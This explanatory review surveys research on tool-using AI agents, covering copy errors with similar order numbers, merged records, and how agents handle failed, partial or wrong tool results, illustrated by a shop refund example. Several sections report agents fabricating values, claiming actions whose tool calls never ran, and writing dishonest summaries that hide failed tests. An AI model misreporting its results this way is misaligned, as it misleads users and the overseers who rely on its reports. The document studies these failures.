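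In context-based copying, the model takes the last few tokens it has written, finds the same sequence in the source and writes what follows it. This is easier to learn, but it is unreliable when the sequence occurs twice and is followed by different text each time.

Wen and colleagues think models copy by an imperfect mixture of tracking position and matching similar sequences. They trained a small model on strings of up to 100 tokens and examined where it attended. It attended to the markers around the source string, as position-based copying would require, and also to places that followed similar sequences. In one failed copy, it repeatedly attended to wrong tokens near the right ones.

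In June 2026, researchers tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.6-plus. The models had to copy strings that were 128 to 4,095 characters long and used only two symbols, or rewrite 200 to 500 measurements as a Python list. A copy counted only if it was exact. All five models failed on a substantial share of the strings, and accuracy fell with length, often to well below 50%.

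A separate test of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.6-plus kept the length at 1,000 symbols and varied the repetition. The researchers repeated a block of 4 to 10 symbols and then changed some of the symbols at random. All three models were less accurate when more of the blocks remained identical. Since the length stayed the same, repetition itself seems to make copying harder. Gemini ran at a low reasoning setting, and DeepSeek and Qwen ran without reasoning, so the results may understate what these models can do.

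The researchers also trained their own models, which gives clearer evidence about the cause. Some used the standard way of encoding position. Others used a new method that gives each token a row and a column and starts a new row at every line break, so that a token and its copy are in the same column. Both kinds then practised on random strings of up to about 1,000 tokens. The table gives the percentage of exact copies for models with 1.4 billion parameters:

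| Strings | Position encoding | 1,000 tokens | 2,000 tokens | 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Standard | 99.6 | 26.8 | 0.0 |
| Random | Rows and columns | 100.0 | 100.0 | 92.0 |
| Repetitive | Standard | 21.6 | 8.7 | 0.0 |
| Repetitive | Rows and columns | 100.0 | 98.1 | 92.6 |

The standard model could copy random strings of the length it was trained on, but it usually failed on repetitive strings of that length. Changing only the position encoding removed most of the errors.

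In *Copying Under Repetition*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026) confirm the difference between random and repetitive text. They gave GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.5 strings of 30 to 3,000 letters to copy. The models copied random letters almost flawlessly, but on long runs of the same letter they often wrote too many or too few. With reasoning off, Qwen3.5 returned nothing for 69 of 250 strings that repeated a single letter and 43 of 250 made up of long runs, but it returned output for all 250 random strings.

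When every letter is the same, the model can only go wrong by stopping at the wrong point, and it can't tell from the preceding letters when to stop. Guo and colleagues saw the same pattern in small models trained on strings of up to 2,000 letters. Near that length, a model with the standard position encoding copied 97% of random strings, 81% of strings with long runs and 26% of single-letter strings, although the last figure varied widely when training was repeated. In a shop's data, the closest equivalent might be an account number with many leading zeros, but those runs of zeros are much shorter than most runs in the test.

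### Two order numbers with the same beginning

Real order numbers often share a prefix, for example because they begin with a date or count upwards. Suppose that the shop uses longer numbers, and that Anna's order is 8840-2517-6093 and Anne's is 8840-2517-7756. Suppose also that the model treats each group of four digits as one token and copies purely by context. To refund Anna, it would proceed as follows:

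1. The agent has written `"order_id":` in its call to the refund tool. In the tool result, the same text comes before both numbers, and 8840 follows it in both.
2. After 8840, the next group is 2517 in both numbers.
3. After 8840-2517, the next group is 6093 in Anna's number and 7756 in Anne's.

In the first two steps, it makes no difference which number the model is copying from. In the third, the context matches both numbers equally well, so the model can switch from Anna's number to Anne's. Considering more of the preceding text wouldn't necessarily help, because the customer's name comes after the order number in the Berg list, so the text just before the two numbers is the same. The model needs position or binding to choose correctly, and both are less reliable in the middle of a long list.

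If the agent switches to another record while copying the order number, it writes 8840-2517-7756. This is a real order number in the right format, so the refund tool may well accept it.

The outcome is different if the numbers share only a middle group, as in 8840-2517-6093 and 9315-2517-7756. A model that matches only the last group it copied could begin with Anna's number and end with Anne's. No order has the resulting number, 8840-2517-7756, so the tool can report an error. Matching the last two groups would avoid this mistake, but it would not help if the numbers shared their first two groups.

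Neither copying study tested order numbers, so we don't know how often such jumps occur. Models copied random letters very well, which suggests random order numbers would be safer than consecutive ones. A harness can also avoid the problem by letting the agent refer to a record without writing out its number.

### Long lists of numbers

An agent may also have to copy hundreds of values, for example when it puts data from a tool result into a program. Haque, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation*, gave 11 open models lists of decimal numbers and asked for Python code with a separate variable for each. Most of the models were fairly old, such as Llama 3.3 70B and Codestral 22B. The researchers used two prompts, with 1,100 runs for each prompt and list length:

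| Numbers in the list | Perfect runs, first prompt | Perfect runs, second prompt | Average share copied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 44.09% | 38.55% | 63.46% |
| 300 | 0% | 0% | 15.65% |
| 500 | 0% | 0% | 7.12% |

A model is less likely to copy a longer list without error, even if it copies each number equally well. If it copies each number correctly with probability *q*, independently of the others, it gets all *N* right with probability *q*ᴺ. With *q* = 0.999, that is about 90% for 100 numbers and 61% for 500. But the models also copied a smaller share of the numbers as the lists grew. The best of them, GPT-OSS-120b, copied all the numbers in lists of 100, an average of 73.9% in lists of 300 and 35.9% in lists of 500.

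Haque and colleagues describe two kinds of failure. In some runs, the model copied a good part of the list and then stopped. In others, it wrote something that looked like code but contained none of the numbers. This second failure happened in 45% of runs with 300 numbers and 57% of runs with 500. Code with missing numbers may still run without an error and give the wrong total.

These figures probably overstate how often models miscopy values. Some runs may have reached a limit on output length, and the scoring treated rounded numbers as missing. That could partly explain why the results look so much worse than those of Guo and colleagues for random letters. Guo and colleagues also used stronger models and at most 3,000 letters, whereas 500 of these numbers come to about 14,500 characters.

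### Merged records in real data

The laboratory results suggest that an agent is more likely to make errors when a tool returns many similar records or when names and numbers repeat. They are weaker evidence of how often an agent will make these errors, because most of the models in the binding experiments were small or old, and the copying experiments used strings much longer or more repetitive than a typical order number. An agent that looks up one order in a short list has a much easier task.

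Some reports describe similar errors in working agents. *Beyond Prompts* (Zhao, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) describes one from a simulated shop, where the model took an item number from order W4689314 and used it in a call about a different order, W8855135. The item number was genuine, as in the $129.00 refund, but it was paired with the wrong order. The study, which mainly used GPT-5.4 mini, shows that the error happens but not how often.

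*Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents* (2026) found that every model family it tested sometimes acted on the wrong event, document or person, although none chose the wrong tool. In one type of failure, the agent emailed the wrong Alex. Some of these errors came from ambiguous requests. When a user asked the agent to delete an old launch plan and there were several, even perfect reading would not have told the agent which one to delete.

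Direct measurements of merged or duplicated records are rare even in data extraction, where models turn documents into tables of records and researchers compare these with the correct ones. *ArticleMiner* (2026), for example, sorts extraction errors into extra values, missing values, wrong types or units, and numbers that are slightly off. It has no separate category for correct values placed in the wrong record.

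In the benchmark from *Beyond Isolated Dots* (2025), models recovered 80% to 90% of the rows that a table should have, but filled only 45% to 56% of the cells. In one example, a model filled two patients' rows with data from one patient's case. The table had the right shape, so a format check would not have found the error. Missing values and failed calculations also lower the share of filled cells, so it can't be used to estimate how often models merge records.

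The opposite error is to split one record into several. In a check of 20 articles about a metal-coating process, *HUGO-CS* (2026) found a case in which the measurements were correct, but a model reported twelve experiments because it had put strength and hardness measurements into separate records. In the refund example, an agent making this error might count one order twice and refund it twice.

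A model can also split a record by referring to the same thing with different identifiers. *Extracting ontology-compliant knowledge from scientific text describing irradiated materials* (2026) merges the resulting duplicates automatically. One of its rules merges two records of the same type if their information differs but doesn't conflict. This makes sense for fragments of a single article, but it would be dangerous for a shop. If one partial record had only Anna's amount and another had only Anne's refund date, the rule could combine them into an order that doesn't exist.

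Asking a model to review the finished records may not reveal such errors. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM)* (2025), researchers deliberately swapped rows and columns in a table of extracted data, misplacing 40 cells. The model that checked the table against the sources missed both swaps and cited page numbers to support the misplaced entries.

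## When do agents report values that no tool returned?

Agents fabricate when they state as fact something that no tool result supports. An agent that pays Anna $129.00 for Anne's order has made a different error, because the amount did come from a tool result. Researchers usually study fabrication through fault injection, in which they make a tool fail or return bad data and then see what the agent tells the user.

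### Failures marked as success

For *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,024 questions that an agent could answer only by using a tool. Each asked for one exact value from a fictional company's systems, such as an account balance or the number of items in stock. The harness forced the model to call the tool, and every call returned the same unusable result, so retrying didn't help. The right response was always to report that the lookup had failed.

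The questions covered eight types of failure, with 128 questions for each. Timeouts and server errors came with the status "error". The other six types came with the status "ok", although the value was missing, unreadable or out of date.

The researchers sorted the responses into four groups. Suppose a user asks for the balance of account ACCT-88213-K, and the tool returns the status "ok" and the value `#Zx!!`.

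- In an honest report, the agent gives no balance and explains that the account service returned an unreadable value.
- In an unfaithful refusal, the agent gives no balance but makes up a reason, such as not being able to access account balances. Looking up balances is exactly what the tool is for.
- In a hedged response, the agent passes on `#Zx!!` and warns that it may be corrupted.
- In a fabrication, the agent states a value without a warning. It may invent a balance, such as $4,182.30, or pass on `#Zx!!` as if that were the balance.

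The dishonest rate is the share of responses that are fabrications or unfaithful refusals, (*N*F + *N*U) / *N*. Another model labelled the responses, and it initially mislabelled many refusals. In 336 questions, the user asked for something outside the tool's described purpose, so an agent that said so was telling the truth. A human annotator checked ten such refusals that the model had labelled unfaithful and disagreed with every label. Sethi and colleagues therefore based their main results on the other 688 questions.

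They mostly tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is now an old model. With a prompt typical of deployed agents, which told it to base its answer on the value the tool returned, 14.1% of its responses were dishonest. Almost all of these were fabrications. The rate depended heavily on the type of failure:

| What the tool returned | Status | Dishonest responses |
|---|---|---|
| `[REDACTED]` instead of the value | ok | 45.3% |
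| A corrupted value | ok | 23.3% |
| An outdated or unavailable value | ok | 18.6% |
| A result without the necessary field | ok | 14.0% |
| An empty result | ok | 8.1% |
| A result cut off before the value | ok | 3.5% |
| A server error | error | 0.0% |
| A timeout | error | 0.0% |

The model reported every failure honestly when the status revealed it. When the status was "ok", the dishonest rate averaged 18.8% across the six types and was highest, at 45.3%, for redacted values. The model did worst when something else appeared in place of the value, and it usually reported the failure when nothing was there.

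In the refund example, if the order lookup times out, the agent will probably tell Anna so. The agent is more likely to make up an amount if a privacy filter replaces the amount of order 1042 with `[REDACTED]` and the lookup still returns a success status.

The instruction to rely on the tool's value may be part of the problem. Without it, the dishonest rate was 10.2%. Three other models, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and two sizes of gpt-oss, also fabricated more often with the instruction, by 6 to 17 percentage points. However, wording the instruction more strongly did not make Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate worse (12.1%). Sethi and colleagues think the main problem is that the prompt gives the model no alternative to answering. In support of this, the rate fell below 1% when they kept the instruction but required the model to declare first whether the lookup had succeeded.

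Many developers build agents with frameworks that come with their own prompts. Sethi and colleagues examined nine of these frameworks and found that none of the prompts included instructions for when a tool fails. They tested three of the prompts with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The dishonest rate was 24.7% with the prompt from CrewAI, 13.4% with LlamaIndex and 12.1% with smolagents. CrewAI's prompt had the strongest wording about having to finish with an answer, which may explain its higher rate. The smolagents figure comes from a live agent loop and the other two from replayed single turns, so only the CrewAI and LlamaIndex figures are directly comparable.

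### A revenue total from half the rows

Each of these questions needed only one value, but agents often have to combine many. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) tested longer tasks, for which the minimum number of tool calls ranged from two to seven. Their agents worked with real files and databases, a local web server and a restricted command line. Some faults were also real. For example, the researchers removed a file's permissions, so the operating system blocked access to it.

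There were 30 tasks and nine types of fault, including timeouts, locked databases, rejected logins and "partial success", in which a tool returned incomplete or altered data that looked normal. Every task had another route to the right answer, so a careful agent could often recover. Four models completed a total of 2,100 runs with a fault. Claude Opus 5.5 then compared each final answer with the correct one:

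| Model | Fabricated | Correct | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 5.5% | 67.6% | 26.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 18.7% | 33.0% | 48.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.0% | 62.9% | 18.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.9% | 18.9% | 55.2% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 was correct almost as often as DeepSeek-V4 but fabricated values more than three times as often. When DeepSeek-V4 failed, it usually reported the failure. An operator who checked only accuracy would miss this difference.

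Partial success was the most dangerous fault for every model. Agents fabricated in 38.3% of these runs overall, and DeepSeek-V4 did so in 27.2%. In one case, a file read returned only half of the rows in a sales table. The agent added them up and reported $32,000 as the total revenue across all rows, when the correct total was $48,750. When the operating system denied permission to read a file, agents fabricated in 15.3% of runs and reported the failure in 78.1%.

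The 38.3% probably understates the effect of partial data, because in 84 of the 307 runs with this fault, it changed nothing. For example, the tool might have returned a single row, which couldn't be cut in half. But Kaynar and colleagues count any wrong or unsupported value as a fabrication, so some of their cases may be ordinary mistakes that the agent would have made without a fault. Such mistakes might also explain why they found fabrication in 14.7% of runs with a timeout, while Sethi and colleagues found none. Long tasks offer more opportunities for error, and two of the four models were fairly weak.

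To test whether the returned data caused the fabrications, the researchers kept the task, the tool and the moment of failure the same and changed only what the tool returned. Agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs when they received misleading partial data, 19.8% when they received a valid but empty result, and 16.0% when the tool denied access. DeepSeek-V4 fabricated in 25% of runs with partial data and none with a denial. Llama 3.1 8B fabricated almost as often with a denial (33%) as with partial data (37%).

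Kaynar and colleagues call the underlying mechanism silent ingestion. The agent accepts bad data the first time it sees it, doesn't mention a problem, and builds its answer on the data. The researchers report that agents that repeated a failing call three or more times fabricated values in 7.0% of runs, compared with 20.7% for those that repeated it at most once. This is evidence against the explanation that agents fabricate because they are running out of steps after several failed attempts.

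This comparison is weaker than it looks. Runs with partial data had the most fabrication, and they count as having no retries because a partial result doesn't look like a failed call. When a tool refused access, the fabrication rate stayed between 11% and 15% however often the agent retried.

More direct evidence comes from runs in which the tool returned partial or malformed data. In 91% of them, the agent repeated the call at most once, and 27.8% of those runs ended in fabrication. But an agent that doesn't repeat a call may still have noticed the problem and looked for the data elsewhere. The retry counts are therefore weaker evidence of silent ingestion than the experiment that changed only the returned data. Fabrication also became more common when the researchers removed the models' written reasoning, which suggests that some agents notice bad data as they reason.

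Kaynar and colleagues conclude that the type of fault matters more than the model. Fault type explained 6.1% of the variance in fabrication and the model explained 3.8%, so most of the variance came from neither.

Cut-off results were among the safest failures in the test by Sethi and colleagues, but partial data was the most dangerous here. The difference is probably due to what was missing. An agent asked for one balance has nothing to report if the result ends before the balance, but an agent asked for a total can still calculate one when half of the rows are missing. Anna's request is of the second kind. If the order lookup returned only the first page and left out the marker for the second, $45.99 would look like a complete answer.

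### Results that contradict the model's memory

An agent can also receive a good result and not use it. In *ToolFailBench*, Soni (2026) gave 19 models 750 questions that required a tool, drawn from finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate, and another 250 that didn't. The tools worked, but they returned values that differed from what a model had probably learned in training, so an agent had to report the tool's value to get the question right.

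Soni distinguished three ways to fail the questions that required a tool. The model could skip the tool, call it but leave the returned value out of the answer, or add invented details, such as a date that wasn't in the result. A rule-based program and two other models voted on how to label each response.

Most models rarely ignored a tool's result. Grok 4.3 did so on 1.7% of questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 4.4% and GPT-5.4 Mini on 5.5%, but Llama 3.1 70B did so on 11.2% and Llama 3.1 8B on 30.4%. No model invented details on more than 2.4% of questions. Models skipped the tool on 12% to 29% of questions. All these rates are shares of the full 750 questions, so a model that often skipped the tool had fewer chances to ignore a result.

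Finance was the hardest field. Excluding the two Llama models, the median model ignored 12.2% of results in finance and 0.7% in cybersecurity, according to the rule-based program alone. Soni suggests that models' strong associations with share prices and company values may compete with the tool's numbers. The program sometimes counted a correct paraphrase as an ignored result, so the 12.2% may be too high. Soni also cautions that the test can't show whether a wrong value came from memory.

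A model has no memory of Anna's orders, so it is unlikely to override their amounts in this way. But it may have learned what shops usually do. If a tool gave a 14-day limit for returns, the agent might tell her 30 days because that is a common policy.

Agents score better on *ToolFailBench* when they accept surprising values, but the test by Sethi and colleagues gives credit for rejecting unusable ones. Telling agents to trust the tool might therefore improve their results on the first test and worsen them on the second.

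### Results without a tool call

Soni left two small models, GLM-4-9B and Mistral 7B, out of the main ranking because they made no valid tool calls on the questions that required one. Some of their answers still gave a plausible value and named a tool as its source. The software that parsed Mistral 7B's replies may have lost some of its calls.

*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) tested 13 models with simulated tools for tasks such as checking the weather and booking appointments. A run counted as fabricated if the agent received no tool output but still reported a result or an action that would have required a tool. GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B never did this. The fabrication rate was 8.0% for o3-mini, 18.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 38.5% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 42.5% for Hermes 3 8B, a version of Llama 3.1.

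The fixed rules behind these figures missed about a third of the cases that another model identified, so the real rates are probably higher. With that model as the judge, the rate for Gemini 2.0 Flash was 65.5%.

The harness was largely responsible. It read tool calls from the model's ordinary text and looked for a line that began with "Final Answer:". If it found one, it ended the run, even if the same reply also contained a tool call. It also didn't stop the model from writing past the call. With this harness, Anna's refund could go wrong as follows:

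1. The model writes a call to the refund tool for $45.99 on order 1042.
2. It continues writing without waiting for a result, and adds a final answer telling Anna that the refund has gone through.
3. The harness finds the final answer and ends the run without executing the call.

Anna believes her money is on its way, but the refund tool never ran. The nine commercial models completed 469 runs without executing a tool call, and in 462 of them the model wrote a call and a final answer in the same reply.

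Fabrication rates from this harness are therefore a poor guide to how the same models behave elsewhere. Qwen2.5-14B made tool calls in 61% of runs with Gurram's harness, but in 93.5% with native function calling, where the model returns its calls in a separate structured format. Using simulated tools seems to matter less. In a pilot with four OpenAI models and a different set of tasks, the fabrication rate was 13.8% with simulated tools and 11.6% with real ones.

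A test that checks only the final answer can easily miss this kind of fabrication. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 63.4% on a simple check for words from a reference text, because its answers mentioned the right city or event. When Gurram also checked which tools had run and what they had returned, the model scored 5.6%.

### What Anthropic's system cards report

Most of the models in these studies are old or small. Some evidence on stronger models comes from system cards, in which AI companies describe their tests of a new model.

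*Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, describes the same behaviour that Gurram found. Earlier Claude models often made up tool calls and results, as if they had used a real command line or database. On prompts that required a capability the model didn't have, Claude Opus 4.5 avoided hallucination 35.1% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 26.0%. Claude Mythos Preview avoided it 84.8% of the time, typically by explaining that it lacked the tool and offering an alternative.

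According to Digital Applied (2026), Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes a test in which models summarized coding sessions where failed tests and unfinished features were in plain view. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a dishonest summary 65.2% of the time, compared with 4.6% for Claude Fable 5 and 3.7% for Claude Opus 4.8. The result for Sonnet 4.6 is a reason not to generalize from the zero rates that Sethi and colleagues found for timeouts and server errors, because a model may honestly report one failed lookup but downplay failures when it summarizes a long piece of work.

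The problem also persists in everyday use. *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026) describes Anthropic's review of 886 internal sessions with Claude Mythos 5, in which the model sometimes skipped checks that would have taken almost no effort and presented guesses as facts.

Newer models are better at reporting that they lack a tool or that a test failed. This doesn't necessarily help when data is partial, because an agent can't report a problem it hasn't detected.

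### Relaying bad data and inventing data

Sethi and colleagues give the same label to an agent that passes on `#Zx!!` as a bank balance and one that invents $4,182.30. Kaynar and colleagues likewise count a total computed from only half the rows as a fabrication. It makes sense to group these errors because in each case the user receives a false or meaningless answer as if it were reliable. Agents could avoid this by adding a warning, but only one of the 5,111 responses in the study by Sethi and colleagues passed on a value with a caveat.

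But some of these errors are likely to do more harm than others. A customer can tell that something went wrong if the agent gives her balance as `#Zx!!` or `[REDACTED]`, but not if it gives an invented figure like $4,182.30. Sethi and colleagues don't report how many of the responses behind the 45.3% for redacted values repeated the placeholder and how many invented a value, so the share of users who would have been misled could be much lower.

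An empty result is harder to classify. When an agent reads missing data as zero or "none", Sethi and colleagues count it as a form of relaying. That reading is clearly wrong for a bank balance, but if Anna asks whether she has any other unpaid orders and a successful search finds none, "none" may be the right answer.

The errors also respond to different remedies. Kaynar and colleagues added an instruction telling the agent to say when data was unavailable and never make up a value. Fabrication fell from 15% to 6% of runs when the agent lacked permission to read a file, but went from 38% to 40% when it received only part of the data. In the second case, the agent can add up every row it received and have no sign that the instruction applies.

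The following cases from the refund example show why it helps to count the errors separately:

| Error | Tool result | What the agent tells Anna | Is the value in the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented value | The amount is `[REDACTED]` | The shop owes her $38.20 | No |
| Relayed value | The amount is `#Zx!!` | The shop owes her #Zx!! | Yes |
| Total from partial data | One page, with no sign of a second | The shop owes her $45.99 in all | Yes |
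| Ignored result | Returns within 14 days | She has 30 days to return goods | No |
| No tool call | None | The shop has refunded $45.99 | There is no result |

A program that searches the tool results for the agent's values could catch the invented $38.20, but it would accept `#Zx!!` and the incomplete total. Kaynar and colleagues found this limit when they used a monitor that made such comparisons. It helped least when the data was partial.

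"Dishonest" also seems the wrong word for the incomplete total if nothing in the result shows that a page is missing, because that is a source error. Kaynar and colleagues' figure for partial data doesn't separate such cases from those in which the agent ignored a visible sign of missing data, so it measures how often agents gave wrong answers but not how often they could have known that data was missing.

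## Do agents notice when a well-formed result is wrong?

Suppose a bug in the shop's database changes the amount of order 1042 from 4599 to 6599. The lookup still succeeds, so an agent that reads the list correctly will pay Anna $65.99 instead of $45.99. To notice this source error, the agent needs something to compare the amount with, such as a message from Anna saying what she paid.

### A broken calculator

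Early research on this question used simple arithmetic. In *Tools Fail*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2024) gave 300 problems to five models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, along with answers from a broken calculator. For (2 + 3) × 5, it might return 21, 205 or −25 instead of 25. The models tended to copy the wrong answer and make up a justification for it, and their accuracy was up to 47% lower than without a calculator. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) found that agents can also do worse with tools than without them when the tools keep returning misleading evidence.

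The models did better when they only had to accept or reject the calculator's answer. Even without a warning that the calculator could be wrong, GPT-4 judged 92% of the answers correctly and GPT-3.5 judged 79% correctly. The larger models could often reject a wrong answer to a problem they couldn't solve themselves. Much of the difficulty therefore seems to be noticing an error while doing another task.

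Whether a model rejected an answer depended more on how many characters had changed than on the size of the numerical error. If this also applied to prices, a change from 4599 to 9599 cents would be about as easy to miss as a change from 4599 to 4699 cents, although the first would cost the shop $50 and the second $1. These models are old, and newer ones may compare numbers differently.

### Problems with and without an error message

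Nobody asks a working agent to judge each result, so it has to notice errors in the middle of a longer task. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) tested whether agents do, using 24 simulated tasks in areas such as travel booking, share trading and file management. The six models formed three pairs, each with a reasoning model and an ordinary one: Claude Haiku 4.5 with and without thinking, DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3, and two versions of Qwen3.

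Of the 1,920 runs, 384 had no fault. In the others, the harness tried to introduce one. Three kinds of fault produced an error message: a timeout, a missing tool, and a renamed parameter that made the tool reject the call. The fourth was a plausible wrong value, such as a number changed by 20% to 60% or a list with one entry missing. Without being told which runs had a fault, another model then read the tool result and what the agent wrote next, and judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem.

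| Fault | Agent reported a problem | Same end state as a fault-free run | Extra steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.8% | 63.3% | 0.0 |
| Timeout | 91.6% | 59.6% | 0.5 |
| Missing tool | 91.2% | 39.9% | 1.5 |
| Renamed parameter | 91.2% | 59.2% | 1.9 |
| Plausible wrong value | 58.8% | 60.4% | 0.6 |

Agents reported a problem in 91.3% of the runs with an error message. The three faults that produce an error message require different responses, but agents noticed them almost equally often. Kraishan concludes that agents react to the error message and pay less attention to the content of a result.

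The 58.8% in the last row overstates how often agents notice a wrong value, because they would have reported a problem in about a quarter of those runs even if the value had been right. This estimate comes from the first row, where agents reported a problem in 26.8% of fault-free runs in which the tool call had succeeded. Some other fault-free runs contained real errors, such as a rejected login. Agents acknowledged 90% of these, and Kraishan left them out of the baseline because the agents were right to report them.

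As a rough correction, suppose that agents that miss a wrong value still report some other problem at the baseline rate *f*. If agents notice a share *q* of wrong values, they report a problem in a share *p* = *q* + (1 − *q*)*f* of runs, so *q* = (*p* − *f*) / (1 − *f*). With *p* = 0.588 and *f* = 0.268, agents noticed about 44% of the wrong values. The same calculation gives 88% for faults with an error message. The 44% is uncertain because the baseline is uncertain and the range for the 58.8% runs from 45.7% to 71.2%.

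False alarms matter even more when errors are rare. If 10 of a shop's 1,000 lookups return a wrong value and its agent behaves as in this experiment, the agent will report a problem with about 6 of the wrong results and 265 of the correct ones. Only about 2% of its reports will identify a real error, so the staff will probably stop reading them.

Kraishan also checked whether each run left the simulated environment in the same state as a fault-free run of the same model. Two fault-free runs agreed only 63.3% of the time, and a missing tool was the only fault that clearly lowered the rate of agreement. The measure ignores what the agent tells the user, which is partly why wrong values seem harmless by it. If an agent tells Anna that the shop owes her $65.99 but changes nothing in the database, the end state is correct.

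Runs in which the agent noticed a problem ended in the right state 55.6% of the time, compared with 55.7% for the others. This comparison is misleading because agents often missed wrong values, and those values rarely affected the end state. Among runs with the same type of fault, noticing was associated with better recovery (odds ratio 1.51). When Kraishan also controlled for the agent's model, the association was weaker and no longer statistically significant (odds ratio 1.29, *p* = 0.098).

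### Silent corrections and ignored doubts

An agent may notice a wrong value and correct it without comment, which Kraishan's method would count as a miss. Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka (2026), in *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, show that this is common in arithmetic. Their agents solved word problems with a calculator that gave a wrong answer to 15% of calls. In one run, the calculator returned 5 for 2 × 3, and Claude Opus 4.8 simply continued with 6.

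Claude Opus 4.8 silently corrected the wrong value in 57% of the cases in which the researchers could tell what had happened to it, and used it in only 9%. Mistral Large 3 silently corrected it in 85% of cases. These percentages are approximate because silent corrections were identified by a keyword search, and checks by human annotators showed that the search missed some and wrongly counted other responses as silent corrections.

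The models behaved differently when they couldn't work out the right value themselves. In a chemistry task, five models looked up the energies of molecules and used a wrong value in 681 of 702 cases (97%). They repeated a faulty lookup only twice in 718 cases. When the first lookup was wrong, each model answered no more than about 4% of the questions correctly. No Claude model took part in this task, but the result should worry a shop more than the arithmetic result does, because an agent can't calculate what Anna paid for an order any more than the models could calculate a molecule's energy. For such values, silent corrections should be rare, and a method like Kraishan's should miss few of them.

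An agent can also express doubt about a wrong result in its reasoning and still pass it on. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) altered the results of web searches, calculations and summaries by another model. On average, the 14 models they tested repeated a plausible wrong search result in 68.0% of their answers. Some of the models' written reasoning contained doubts about a result and even the right answer, but the final answer still gave the wrong one and rarely warned the user.

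Trusting a search engine is often sensible, since a model's own knowledge may be out of date. Yang and colleagues therefore looked separately at questions that a model had answered correctly without any tool. The wrong search result replaced the right answer in 56.4% of these cases. For four stronger models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8, it did so in 33% to 40% of cases on a smaller set of questions.

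### From noticing to the right answer

To correct a wrong value, an agent has to notice it, obtain the right one and use it. *RITE* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measured these steps separately in nine e-commerce workflows that a company had used in production, including recommending products and summarizing live sales broadcasts.

The researchers chose 167 points in recordings of these workflows and made three versions of each. The agent received the same history up to that point, and then either the correct value, a plausible wrong value or an open failure. It could continue for up to 25 steps. Calling the original tool again was meant to give the agent the correct value, so every case had a way out. Ten models took part, and another model judged whether their final answers completed the task:

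| Value the agent received | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Range for all ten models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 76.5% | 71.6% | 71.6–82.7% |
| Open failure | 50.7% | 52.6% | 50.7–56.4% |
| Plausible but wrong | 40.3% | 36.3% | 27.7–40.3% |

Every model did worse with a wrong value than with no value. The success rates may be too low because the judge was strict. In a check of 100 runs, it accepted 69 answers, while a majority of human annotators accepted 89. The same judge scored all three versions, however, so its strictness matters less when comparing them.

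Agents noticed between 20.8% and 33.6% of wrong values, depending on the model, with Claude Opus 4.8 noticing the most. Kraishan's figure was much higher, at 58.8%, but it counted any sign that the agent saw a problem, while Zhang and colleagues also required the agent to act on it, such as by consulting another tool. By this stricter standard, agents noticed only 47% to 59% of open failures. The wrong values may also have been harder to spot, since Zhang and colleagues chose them to look plausible in a real workflow.

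Agents called the original tool again in only 147 of the 1,575 runs with a wrong value, or about 9%. GLM-5.2 noticed 21.7% of wrong values but called the tool again in only 7.1% of runs.

Going back produced the correct value in 87 of the 147 runs. In the other 60, the new result matched neither the correct value nor the wrong one. This could be because some agents used different arguments or because calls without a matching recording went to live tools.

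When agents noticed the error, they succeeded in 65.5% of runs if they called the original tool again and in 38.7% if they didn't. The average success rate across all runs with a wrong value was about 33%, so noticing helped little unless the agent called the tool again. The agents that did may have had easier cases, in which case the benefit of calling again is smaller than these figures suggest.

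About a third of the agents that noticed the error and called the tool again still failed. In one run, Qwen3.6-35B received a time window that was 140 seconds off. It called the tool again because of a different error, received the correct window and used it to fetch the comments on a broadcast. It later made up a ten-minute window and analysed the wrong comment. Other agents merged two results instead of choosing one, or added claims that no result supported. In the refund example, an agent might obtain the correct $45.99 on a second lookup and then subtract a return fee that doesn't exist.

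Larger models may not solve these problems. *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested six open-weight models on other tasks. A tenfold increase in model size was associated with an 18-point rise in success when there were no faults, but only a 5-point rise in recovery from faults.

### Which wrong values do the most damage

Zhang and colleagues used six types of wrong value. The examples in this table are invented to fit the shop, and the last column shows success with the wrong value as a share of success with the correct one:

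| Type of error | Example | Noticed | Success | Share of normal success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Category too broad or too narrow | "Footwear" for "running shoes" | 9.9% | 14.0% | 18.0% |
| Neighbouring category | "Boots" for "running shoes" | 12.1% | 19.9% | 29.2% |
| Number in a neighbouring range | 16 days since delivery instead of 12 | 34.2% | 22.4% | 29.7% |
| Similar words, different meaning | "Refund requested" for "refund approved" | 23.1% | 30.7% | 38.2% |
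| Wrong detail about the right person | Paid by card instead of by invoice | 26.8% | 47.9% | 56.2% |
| Similar but wrong person or item | Anne Berg for Anna Berg | 25.8% | 50.7% | 60.8% |

Wrong categories did the most damage, and agents rarely noticed them. The researchers suggest this is because a category looks wrong only in context. In one case, a user read about the stock market, but their history listed an article under "Pet" and "Cat". GLM-5.2 asked for summaries of the user's videos and found comedy and daily life but no finance. It took the lack of finance as confirmation that the user liked pets, and it recommended cat food and litter.

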